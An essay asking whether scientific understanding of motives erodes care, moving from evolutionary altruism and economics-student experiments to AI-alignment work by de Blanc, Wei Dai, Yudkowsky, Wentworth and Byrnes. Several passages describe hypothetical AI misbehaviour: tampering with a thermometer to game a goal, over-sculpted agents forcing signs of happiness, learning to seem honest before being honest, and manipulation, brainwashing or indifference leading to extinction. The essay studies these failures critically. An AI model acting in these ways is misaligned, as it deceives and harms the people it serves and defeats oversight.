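*Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, distinguishes evolutionary from psychological altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it improves another creature's chances of surviving and reproducing and reduces the actor's own. A person is altruistic in the psychological sense if she wants someone else's good as an end in itself. A mother who loves her son for his own sake is a psychological altruist, but her care may not be evolutionary altruism, because raising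 children counts towards her own reproductive success. A rich man who gives away the money that would have supported a large family, purely because he wants his name on a hospital, may be an evolutionary altruist with a selfish motive.

Sober and Wilson also argued that natural selection probably produced some genuinely altruistic desires. In their example, a mother who wants only to feel good would help her crying son because the noise distresses her and she believes that helping will end the distress. She would fail him whenever she wasn't distressed or found an easier way to feel better, such as closing the door. A mother who also wants him to do well has a second motive to help, so her children should survive more often.

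The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that selection could have given the pleasure-seeking mother an unshakeable belief that only helping would make her feel better, in which case she might be just as reliable. His objection shows that Sober and Wilson have not proved that altruistic desires exist, but it does not support the colleague's claim that kin selection shows the mother's motive to be selfish.

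### Losing a justification and losing a feeling

A mother who sees the flaws in every debunking argument may still feel uneasy when she thinks about oxytocin's role in her love. Kahane says that bad arguments often keep influencing people who have consciously rejected them. His example is the tension between admiring someone's beauty and knowing that the admiration evolved to pick out healthy, fertile mates. The feeling may then weaken even though its justification is intact. The opposite can also happen. A mother who became convinced that her love was unjustified would probably still run to her son if he fell.

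Philosophical argument can address only whether caring is justified. Research on economics students gives some indirect evidence about whether theories of human motives change how people behave. Standard introductory courses rely heavily on a model in which people pursue their own interests, so these students spend months studying an unflattering account of human motives, a much longer exposure than reading a page of Crick.

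Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students at Cornell University play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $2 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economics students defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. Part of the gap arose because men defected more often and more of the economics students were men. After allowing for sex, age and the rules of the game, economics students were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect.

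In one version of the game, players could get to know each other and make unenforceable promises to cooperate. The gap almost vanished in that version, with 28.6 per cent of economics students defecting and 25.9 per cent of the others. This suggests that whatever made the economics students less cooperative with near-strangers had little effect once they had made someone a promise.

The difference might come from what economists teach or from who chooses to study it. Frank and colleagues looked for an effect of teaching by comparing students at different stages, in the versions of the game without promises:

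| Share of choices to defect | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics students | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |

Other students seemed to become more cooperative as they went through university, while economics students hardly changed. But there was already a gap of 20 points in the first two years, and it grew to about 30. Most of the gap may therefore reflect who chose economics, although some of the younger students would already have taken economics courses. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence about the cause was weaker than their evidence for the difference.

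They also asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they would report a billing error in their favour. The share of students whose answers became less honest was largest in an economics class where the lecturer emphasised self-interest, smaller in another economics class, and smallest in an astronomy class. *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen, 1996) repeated the survey in four large classes at George Washington University. Only two of the 16 changes it measured were significant even by a lenient standard, and those two were in opposite directions. Chance alone would produce one or two.

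Yezer and colleagues thought it better to watch what students did. They left unsealed, stamped and addressed envelopes, each containing ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan, in 64 classrooms shortly before lessons. Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes left before advanced economics classes and 10 of the 32 left before other classes. The sample was small, the difference was significant only by the same lenient standard, and the researchers could not tell whether it came from the courses or the students. But the result does not support the idea that economists' theories make people dishonest, and it raises the possibility that economics students are simply franker about their selfishness in surveys.

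More recent studies have mostly pointed to selection. The Stand-Up Economist's literature review *Are economists selfish* describes research by Frey and Meier (2003) on students at the University of Zurich, who could choose to give small sums to funds for needy and foreign students. Business economics students were more selfish than average, but Frey and Meier concluded that this was because of who chose the subject. Political economy students were no more selfish than others.

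Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, separate the two explanations better. They compared how much students' attitudes changed during four intermediate economics courses with how much other students' attitudes changed over the same period, so differences already present at the start did not affect the result. They found no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish students believed other people to be, whatever the course covered. The students all attended the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and a single course may be too short to reveal a slow change.

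Some evidence points the other way. *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee) found in a laboratory experiment that even brief exposure to the assumptions of standard economics made people behave more selfishly. The experiment avoids the problem of self-selection into economics, but participants may have taken the material as a hint about how to play the experimenters' games. *Economics students* (Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2022) takes a middle position, describing such students as "self-selected in preferences and indoctrinated in beliefs". The claim about beliefs conflicts with what Girardi and colleagues found.

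Beliefs about others could matter even if nobody's own preferences changed. When Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would defect, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect too. If the mother came to believe her colleague's theory that all kindness is disguised self-interest, she might still love her son as before but stop feeling grateful to the neighbour who brings her supper.

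## When the concepts that values refer to are replaced

The mother who learns about kin selection changes her beliefs about her love, but she still has a son and still loves him. A new theory can also change what a person believes there is to love. Suppose someone who cares about people's pain and choices adopts a complete physical theory whose basic terms are particles and fields. "Pain", "choice" and "person" are not among those terms, and it is not obvious what happens to her caring. The most exact statement of this problem comes from research on artificial agents, because a programmer who writes down a goal has to specify what its words refer to.

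### A goal that no longer fits the model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a utility function, which gives each state in the model a number for how good it is. He calls the model the agent's ontology, meaning the things and properties it uses to represent the world. If the agent switches to a better model, the old utility function may give no numbers for the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

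In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but it can no longer tell which predicted outcomes meet its goal.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way and tries to maximise the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that change. For example, an agent whose goal was a certain thermometer reading could tamper with the thermometer instead of changing the temperature.

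He proposes instead to translate the old values into the new model. He works with simple models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to another state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. The translation is a map that gives, for each new state *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old state *t*. The value of a new state is then an average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

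*U*new(*s*) = Σ *P*(*t* | *s*) × *U*old(*t*)

The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. De Blanc wants them to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels the programmers gave the states, and to match the states almost one for one when the models are almost alike. He therefore looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model simulate the other. The agent translates a state of the new model into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch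 in both directions.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

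His program started from random guesses and improved them step by step. Over ten runs it reached several different answers, and the best one gave this translation:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. It is not clear why anyone with that goal should half want the middle square.

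De Blanc points out that the agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. This is true of the old squares, each of which returns to itself at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle square does so only about 28 per cent of the time because the old model had no corresponding square.

He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to models of this kind, and takes too much computation when the models are large. It also doesn't cover agents that acquire new senses, or models in which time and space are continuous. A further limit matters for care, because the method cannot detect when nothing in the new model corresponds to what the agent valued. The probabilities for each new state add up to one, so every new state receives some value, and the search returns the best match available.

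### The robot that collected change

De Blanc ended by saying that humans face ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out how they cope. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, took up the suggestion in "Ontological Crisis in Humans" (2012). He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, school-level physics, and some rudimentary psychology for predicting people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes as input a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives particles instead, it produces an error that crashes the robot.

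Wei Dai thinks that human values have the same weakness. In the models people use every day, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter are basic kinds of thing, and human values seem to apply to those kinds. A person's pain is like a label attached to her in these models, and physics contains no such labels. Even selfishness depends on the everyday model, because a man who uses it only has to treat the thing he thinks of as "me" differently from everything else to put himself first. To be selfish, an agent that represented the world only as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles were itself.

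Yet people learn physics without crashing. Wei Dai's explanation is that they keep their everyday model and their values, and add rules for consulting physics in particular circumstances. For example, someone who has studied neurology still sees that a friend is sad, and uses knowledge of the brain to decide whether a sleeping tablet is a good idea. Wei Dai calls this rather clever, since it lets people benefit from physics without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

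This is a psychological counterpart of Sellars's proposal to join the language of persons to the scientific image, and it helps to explain why reading a page of Crick changes so little. It also means that the fact that ordinary care has survived so far is weak evidence about what would happen if people fully replaced the concepts their values refer to, because hardly anyone has done so.

### Eight states and a ninth

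As a small example of a full replacement, suppose that the old model has two states for a woman, "in pain", with a value of −10, and "not in pain", with a value of 0. The new model describes three groups of neurons, A, B and C, each either firing or silent, which gives eight possible states. Neurologists discover that she is in pain in three of these states, those in which A is firing together with B, C or both.

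Anyone who cared about her pain can now assign −10 to each of the three painful physical states and 0 to each of the other five. If all eight are equally likely, the expected value is 3/8 × −10, or −3.75. A tablet that silences B leaves four equally likely states, and only the one with both A and C firing is painful, so the expected value rises to −2.5. The tablet is worth taking if its side effects lower the value by less than 1.25. Someone who had never heard of neurons, but knew that the tablet cut the chance of pain from 37.5 to 25 per cent, would reach the same conclusion. For these states, a complete physical description does not change how much her pain matters or what to do about it.

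Suppose engineers copy groups A and B onto a chip, but not C or her memory, face or voice, and set both groups firing. The neurologists' rule was about the states of a whole brain, so it does not cover the chip. If the engineers switch the chip off, they lose something they value at 6. They should switch it off if it is in pain, and leave it running if it is not or if they decide to count it as half a case of pain, worth −5. They know every physical fact about the chip, but their old values do not determine which number to use.

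A method like de Blanc's would give them one. It might match the chip to "in pain" with a probability of 0.7, giving a value of −7, and they would switch it off. But the engineers wanted to know whether the chip feels pain, and the 0.7 would measure how closely its behaviour resembles that of a person in pain.

Parfit would say there is an answer, because he thought that whether a patient is in pain is a real question. In that case there is something the engineers don't know. But if "pain" is only a category that people drew around familiar cases, there may be nothing more to discover, and the engineers will have to decide what counts as pain.

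Wei Dai expects more such cases if people become able to copy minds in large numbers or merge them, and he doubts that patching the everyday model will be enough. Some readers replied that they saw no crisis, since learning that apples consist of atoms does not put anyone off eating them. He answered that people already disagree about when a foetus can feel pain that matters, and about which animals can. He also took seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to extend human values, and that a kind of nihilism would then be justified. The example suggests that such nihilism would be too sweeping, because the woman's three painful states would be as bad as before even if nothing could settle the value of the chip.

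### Attaching old feelings to new descriptions

The calculation for the eight states combines two steps. A map assigns each physical state an everyday concept, and the old values then apply to that concept. One reply to Wei Dai is that people have always done this, since the world acts on their senses, their brains form concepts, and they apply their values to those concepts. Physics only describes the first step in more detail. Wei Dai objected that a usable map would have to accept any possible state of the world, and nobody knows what that map is. The brain's own way of forming concepts can't serve as the map because it makes mistakes. For example, it would classify a cheerful patient with pathological crying as sad.

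Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues that people should nevertheless look for such a map instead of giving up what they value. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members imagine moving particles, feel no warmth at the thought, and conclude in horror that the universe contains only particles and that heat is an illusion. Yudkowsky says they should conclude that warm water is still warm and that they now know what warmth consists of.

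He thinks the claim "there is really no such thing as heat" rests on an unstated value judgement that heat is worth caring about only if it is one of the basic ingredients of physics. The discovery about particles does not imply that judgement. By default, he says, people should feel about the parts what they felt about the whole.

Yudkowsky also explains why the default is hard to follow. Human emotions respond automatically to a built-in picture of the world, not to the abstract models people learn later. This would explain Malcolm's report that speech stopped seeming like speech when he thought of it as the product of neurons. On Yudkowsky's view, the lost feeling is not evidence that anything is missing from the world. Since people cannot rewire their emotions, he suggests they deliberately picture warmth whenever they picture fast particles. The husband who thinks about his wife's cortisol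 could likewise make himself remember her face in front of her colleagues each time the word comes to mind.

Yudkowsky admits that the argument has a limit. He compares a confused person, who feels drawn to warmth but does not know what to make of the discovery, with two agents, one that has stopped valuing warmth and one that values the motion of particles as it once valued warmth. Both agents are consistent and neither has any reason to become like the other, so wanting to be consistent does not help the confused person choose between them. Yudkowsky can only appeal to feelings the person still has, and ask whether it would be sensible to end up valuing nothing. That is a good reply to someone who thinks neuroscience obliges him to stop caring, but it gives someone who has already stopped no reason to start again.

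Cases in which people valued something because of a false theory are harder. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric was the valuable thing. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, it could despair, or it could start valuing whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feeling for warmth that people had before the theory, and attach it to what warmth turned out to be.

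A woman who is kind to strangers because she believes that God gave each of them an equal soul faces the same choice if she loses her faith. She could go back to the feelings she had before she learned any doctrine, but those feelings may extend only to people she knows. Yudkowsky counts this among the arguments against going back, noting that babies are not born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and that Christian teaching about souls seems to have helped turn people against slavery. If so, a belief about the self that reductionists reject once widened concern, which is the reverse of what Parfit and Śāntideva expected. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's moral outlook should survive when she discards the theory behind it.

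### Trees and ghosts

Heat is real even though it is not fundamental, but some things that people have cared about are not real, which is a different problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth asks what an AI assistant should do for a man who values the happiness of ghosts. The man wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but ghosts do not exist.

Wentworth's explanation of how this can happen starts from the fact that people care about things they infer but never observe directly. Light reaches the eye, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth holds that human values apply to the latent variables in people's models of the world. The pointers problem is his name for the question of what, if anything, these variables correspond to outside the model.

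He insists that people value how things actually are, not their own estimates of them. If an assistant showed someone pictures of possible worlds and asked her to rank them, she might fail to notice a massacre that nobody had photographed. The assistant could wrongly conclude from her rankings that she objects to massacres only when they appear in the news. Her behaviour would not correct this mistake, because much of what people care about never affects what they do. People can hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, even if they never find out.

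An assistant that knows more than the person it serves will therefore make her mistakes if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses its own, the things she values may not appear in it. Wentworth does not offer a solution, but he thinks some cases are hopeful. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model could find that pattern useful for prediction. Usefulness for prediction is close to Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real, and pain seems likely to pass it, because knowing that someone is in pain helps to predict a great deal about her.

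Passing the test may not satisfy everyone. Illusionists hold that the felt quality of pain, like ghosts, does not exist, and someone who thinks pain mattered because of this quality will not accept the pattern as a substitute. Most disputes about whether science leaves room for care are about which of the things people care about are like trees and which are like ghosts, and no general procedure for translating between models can decide that in advance.

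A reviewer of Wentworth's post noticed its similarity to de Blanc's paper and sketched another approach. The agent keeps one everyday model permanently, and considers a more detailed theory only if it comes with an interpretation that maps its states onto the everyday ones. The value of a detailed state is the value of the everyday state it maps to. Such an agent would never have an ontological crisis, and it resembles the people in Wei Dai's account who keep their old model and add to it. But it could never seriously consider a theory that couldn't be interpreted as including persons, even if the theory were true.

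### Whether complete prediction leaves room for respect

The concept of pain has a good chance of surviving translation into mechanistic terms, but Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that something else we care about, a person's ability to make up her own mind, probably does not. He came to the question while looking for a way to stop an advanced AI from manipulating people, which led him to seek a definition of manipulation that would still work after the AI's model of the world changes.

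Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think about choice. When they watch someone drink coffee, they cannot predict each movement of her arm, but they can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. They experience the unpredictability as part of her nature, not as a gap in their knowledge, and they describe the predictable result as what she wants. They also picture a self inside her that does the wanting and is the ultimate cause of her actions. Any explanation of where her wants come from then seems to take something away from her. If she learns that she wants lunch because her empty stomach released the hormone ghrelin, she may feel a little like a puppet.

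Byrnes argues that people use this picture to recognise manipulation and assign responsibility. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Ahmed was Bob's instrument. But no one's will is uncaused, so Byrnes calls the picture a messed-up ontology. He concludes that the better someone can model another person, "the less coherent is the idea that they are expressing their agency". A programmer does not wonder whether she is letting her code fulfil itself, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to see people in much the same way.

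This is a more precise version of the argument for displacement, and it does not claim that prediction makes anyone cold. Suppose the woman at the kitchen table is deciding whether to move in with her sister, and her friend can predict exactly how she will respond to anything. The woman will go if the friend mentions the low rent first and stay if the friend mentions the son's school first. Both facts are true, and the friend has to mention something first. The friend can still want the woman to be happy, but she would struggle to say what leaving the decision to the woman would mean.

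Dennett distinguishes causes that work through a person's reasoning from causes that bypass it. This distinction rules out drugs and electrodes, and perhaps brainwashing. It does not help the friend choose, because both of her options give the woman true information to reason with.

Byrnes considers several other ways to define the difference between counsel and manipulation:

- An AI could compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, and avoid causing any change. But telling her a plain fact can change what she wants. Max Harms, who proposed a version of this in 2024, presented it as a stopgap.
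- An AI could give information without caring what she concludes. Byrnes thinks that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and a change in her beliefs will often change her desires.
- Researchers could accept that agency is relative to an observer, and say that someone is an agent when her goals are easier to predict than her actions. Temperature is also useful only to observers who cannot track every particle. But a man whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who then made them by ingenious means, would still count as an agent.
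- An AI could treat as counsel whatever would move a person towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes takes this more seriously, but he does not know how to train an AI to want it, or whether such reflection would have a definite result.

Yudkowsky lists moral responsibility and helping people get what they want among the things worth rescuing. Byrnes differs from him, and the comparison with temperature shows where. The species that valued warmth could keep its value because the motion of particles does everything that heat was supposed to do. Byrnes has looked for something in the world that does what free choice was supposed to do, and he suspects that nothing suitable exists. His survey covers the proposals he knows of, so it is evidence that the problem is hard but does not prove that it has no solution.

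Wentworth, replying to a draft, gave a reason to expect that a definition exists. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and it would fail if the part working on one subproblem kept taking over the parts working on others. He concluded that any successful mind must contain some form of non-interference, which might serve as a definition. He admitted that the argument does not say what the definition would be. Byrnes answered that human minds are not divided into separate parts in this way. Someone drying a sweater before a party keeps the party in mind throughout, as someone looking at one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. Wentworth replied that people forget their larger purposes all the time.

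Many people deny that the will is uncaused and still respect one another's decisions, which is somewhat reassuring. Byrnes compares them to an engineer who calculates lunar trajectories and still sees the moon follow her home at night. But the engineer does not use the illusion in her calculations. Similarly, if an AI predicted people with one model and kept its concept of manipulation in another, the concept might not affect its plans. Byrnes adds that people who become skilled at influencing others generally keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership.

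The last point is an observation about human behaviour, and Byrnes supports it only with the titles of self-help books. It also leaves out people who hold back. The friend could tell the woman about the rent and the school together, admit that she hopes the woman will stay, and ask what else is worrying her. The woman's will would still have causes, and a perfect predictor would know how the conversation would end. But she would have the means to notice and resist the friend's influence, and Bob denied Ahmed those means.

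Byrnes ends his discussion of human helpfulness by asking why he should want people to be free from manipulation if the idea is confused. He mentions that Wei Dai's essay raised this question without answering it. He has yet to set out his own answer, but says it is something like "it all adds up to normality".

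## Whether a superhuman agent with human social instincts would still care

Byrnes doubts that a superhuman predictor would keep seeing people's choices as their own, but he has spent much longer on whether it could care how they feel. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general artificial intelligence that learns and is motivated by algorithms like the brain's. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, code that scores what happens to the agent and plays the role of a person's inborn reactions. The agent would learn its other desires from those scores.

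Byrnes imagines that a research group has built a superhuman agent, found that it lies and cheats with no regard for human welfare, and asked him what reward function to use instead. He would start from human social instincts. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like agents should be able to as well, and that if people can't, there is little hope whatever anyone builds.

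Byrnes would copy two human drives into the agent, sympathy reward and what he calls approval reward, which is the pleasure people get when others think well of them. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, perhaps by making the agent class everybody as a friend. But on his account people draw on their own experience of a feeling to recognise it in others, so an agent that had never felt spite might fail to notice it. He is not confident about any of this. He thinks his scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he expects even his favourite plan to fail.

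### Predicting people without thinking of them as people

On Byrnes's hypothesis, sympathy starts only when the brain registers that it is thinking of another person. People do this constantly, since they have no better way of dealing with one another, but a superhuman agent might have one. The worry can be put like this:

1. The agent feels sympathy for someone only while it thinks of her as a person.
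2. It can predict and influence her without thinking of her as a person.
3. It has little other reason to think of her as a person, and some reason to avoid it.
4. So it will seldom feel sympathy for her.

The agent need not have any false beliefs. If asked whether the woman at the kitchen table was unhappy, it would say yes. It still has the concept of a person and values what happens to people, so it has not gone through an ontological crisis, but it seldom uses the concept.

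An agent could satisfy premise 2 without modelling people's minds or, as Nozick's Martians do, their physics. Suppose one manages rents for a city. From thousands of payment records it learns that tenants who miss a month after always paying on the first nearly always pay within three weeks if they get a letter on a Tuesday. It sends the woman a letter on Tuesday and correctly predicts that she will pay, without considering the lost job or her tears.

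Premise 3 is plausible because sympathy for someone who is suffering is unpleasant, and an agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid unpleasant thoughts. People do this too, but they lose information by doing it. A neighbour who turns up the television to drown out the woman's crying no longer knows what is going on next door. A commenter on Byrnes's 2024 essay *Against empathy-by-default* points out that this loss hardly matters when the other person has no power. For the rent agent it would hardly matter even if she were powerful, because the agent can predict her payments just as well without thinking about her feelings. The agent should therefore be more tempted than the neighbour to avoid thinking about her suffering.

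How much people care about a creature does not closely follow how predictable it is. Few people care about flies, though hardly anyone can predict where one will land, and parents care about their babies even though they can often predict to within a few minutes when the baby will cry for milk. Byrnes fears that an AGI might be as indifferent to human welfare as most people are to the welfare of bacteria. That comparison seems to support the worry, but bacteria also have no faces or voices and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. Byrnes also describes people who think of bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start caring about bees, though the bees have not become harder to predict. Care seems to depend on which things set off a person's social reactions, and the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have some say in that.

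### Training the trigger

The programmers could use existing machine learning methods to detect human faces and speech. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, and rely on people's own concern for animals to protect them. He also wants to avoid an agent that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The agent would watch a lot of video and talk with people, and each face or voice would help train the learned part of its trigger, as each patient does for a nurse. Byrnes would probably also make paying attention to people rewarding in itself, which would offset the agent's temptation to look away.

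In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes asks how long this sort of training should continue. He distinguishes learning what the world is like from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief but leaves their desires the same, whereas trying a new activity and loving it gives them a new desire. Learning what to want gradually fits an agent's desires to its reward function, including the function's loopholes. If part of the agent's score came from signs that people were happy, it could raise the score by forcing people to produce those signs. He calls this over-sculpting.

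The programmers could stop the agent's desires from changing, but its beliefs would still change. It might replace a concept it had learned to care about with a more accurate one. Byrnes thinks the new concept might start out neutral, leaving the agent indifferent to whatever it described. In this case of under-sculpting, a better understanding of people could end the agent's care for them. The agent could stop caring about misery without being persuaded that misery does not matter, because its more accurate concept would have no feeling attached.

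Human compassion seems to avoid both problems to some extent. Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a button each day. On the first day, pressing it would prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. Byrnes would press the button on the first day and refuse on the tenth, even though nobody would ever find out. An agent whose only bad experiences came from getting caught would have no reason to refuse, and each deal it got away with would make it more willing to accept the next.

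He suggests that people differ from this agent partly because they find the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant, and partly because their brains do not unlearn that reaction. He hypothesizes that the learned part of the reaction's trigger updates only when other people are physically present. When they are absent, it still works but doesn't change, so most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who are far away.

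If learning pauses while nobody is there, the clerk who decides benefit claims from forms will not lose his sympathy by handling them. He could still stop feeling it if he began to think about files instead of claimants, because he never had any feeling for files. An agent could likewise keep its sympathy for "persons" but stop feeling it for the people it deals with if it began to think of them as "accounts likely to pay late".

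In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says his earlier explanation overstated the connection between pausing such updates and being kind. A pause alone produces things like phobias, as when someone stays afraid of spiders after meeting thousands of harmless ones. Kindness comes from a reward that depends on whether one believes the other person is happy. He finds both stopping and continuing the updates intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continuing because that is what happens to people.

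If the updates continue, the agent's sympathy depends on what it learns from dealing with people, and history suggests that seeing their faces and hearing their voices may not be enough to sustain it. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that before the eighteenth century almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day. That ignores the slaves' own objections, but it is true of a great many owners. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, a possible explanation is that owners could see slaves as enemies or as unimportant. The programmers could remove the category of enemy, but it would be harder to ensure that the agent saw people as important. Importance depends on how much seems to be at stake, and a superhuman agent might feel that very little was at stake in dealing with any particular person.

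Byrnes also speculates that until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive. Mesopotamians fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, people later learned not to react to a carved face, so a face alone does not guarantee a social reaction. But a statue never answers when someone speaks to it. An agent that talked to people every day would get much better evidence that someone was there.

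### Whether thinking of someone's feelings is enough

People may be so complicated that even a superhuman agent would do best to think of them as people. One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argues that human brains are very good at simulating humans, so the efficient way for a person to predict what someone will do is to simulate her thoughts. Dennett's argument about patterns supports a similar conclusion for agents with other kinds of brain. Predicting from physics how a woman will react to good news takes far more calculation than working out what she will believe, and even a very fast computer could presumably use that time for something else.

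This does not rule out the rent agent, whose shortcut takes even less computation, but that shortcut works only for rent. Payment records would not help much if the agent had to advise the woman, negotiate with her, or guess how she would take the news of her sister's illness. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for agents with narrow tasks, and the agents people fear most would have broader ones.

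A person can think about someone's feelings without caring about them. Another commenter describes winning a strategy game with a late flash of insight, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. It therefore matters whether thinking about another person's feelings automatically produces concern, and Byrnes and the AI researcher Beren Millidge disagree on this.

Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a basic form of empathy arises from the way brains learn to predict reward. The brain has only a few crude reward signals but meets an enormous variety of situations, so it has to learn to guess how rewarding a new situation will be from how much it resembles familiar ones. Watching a friend get a hug resembles getting one, so some of the good feeling should carry over, even in an agent whose rewards are entirely selfish. Millidge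 thinks evolution has often reduced this natural empathy, for example towards rivals.

Byrnes replies with an analogy to tofu and feta. They look alike, but an adult's opinion of tofu has no effect on her opinion of feta, because she has tasted both and her brain has learned to tell them apart. It can just as easily learn to tell her own lunch from someone else's, because only her own fills her stomach. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly feel good about somebody else's hug, but the feeling fades because that hug brings the baby no reward. Byrnes thinks that this spillover "doesn't even last five minutes".

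Byrnes accepts that some overlap remains, since thinking about one's own happiness and thinking about a friend's both use the idea of happiness. He thinks evolution may have built sympathy partly out of this overlap. But the feeling can last only if something stops the brain from correcting it. In his theory, learning pauses during the moments when one person registers another's feeling. He says Millidge's reply to him also seemed to appeal to a special mechanism, though a vague one, so they may disagree less than their titles suggest.

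Byrnes has the stronger argument about spillover. A superhuman agent would be unusually good at noticing differences between itself and other people, so accidental empathy should disappear faster in it than in a baby. He replies similarly to the suggestion that children become kind because other people's well-being usually predicts their own. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep avoiding the driver's seat once he was old enough. An agent that was kind only because it needed people would likewise have no reason to continue once it stopped needing them, so sympathy would have to be part of its reward function for it to keep caring.

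### Wanting people's approval

An agent that wants people to admire it has to consider what they think of it, so approval reward could keep drawing its attention back to people as people, even when sympathy made this unpleasant. Byrnes thinks an agent with sympathy reward alone would try to maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Among people, the wish for approval develops into pride in keeping promises and respecting what others want, which works against such an outcome.

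Byrnes is unsure whether that pride would survive in an agent far more powerful than everybody else, and he presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that an agent that likes being admired could brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist adds that Byrnes is honest largely because he imagines being caught in a lie and feeling ashamed, whereas a superhuman agent could devise lies that nobody would ever detect.

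The optimist answers that this misdescribes Byrnes's motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the listener wouldn't mind the lie, and he is happy to contradict people who will think less of him for it when he is sure he is right. Honesty is part of how he sees himself. People can also care about how they would look to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the character into liking them.

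Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. If it only learns what pleases a particular person, it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He would prefer an agent that hates confusion, enjoys understanding things, and comes to take pride in sharing what it understands. He thinks his own scruples developed this way.

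The cartoon character removes the agent's motive to manipulate people for their approval, because the agent's pride doesn't depend on what any actual person thinks. But it also gives the agent less reason to think about people. The agent could be scrupulously honest with the woman in the kitchen while taking no interest in how she was. To take an interest in her, it would also have to take pride in being kind.

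### How far doctors are a precedent

Many medical students learn in detail how bodies work without losing empathy. This may offer only limited reassurance about a superhuman agent, which would differ from a doctor in ways that matter here.

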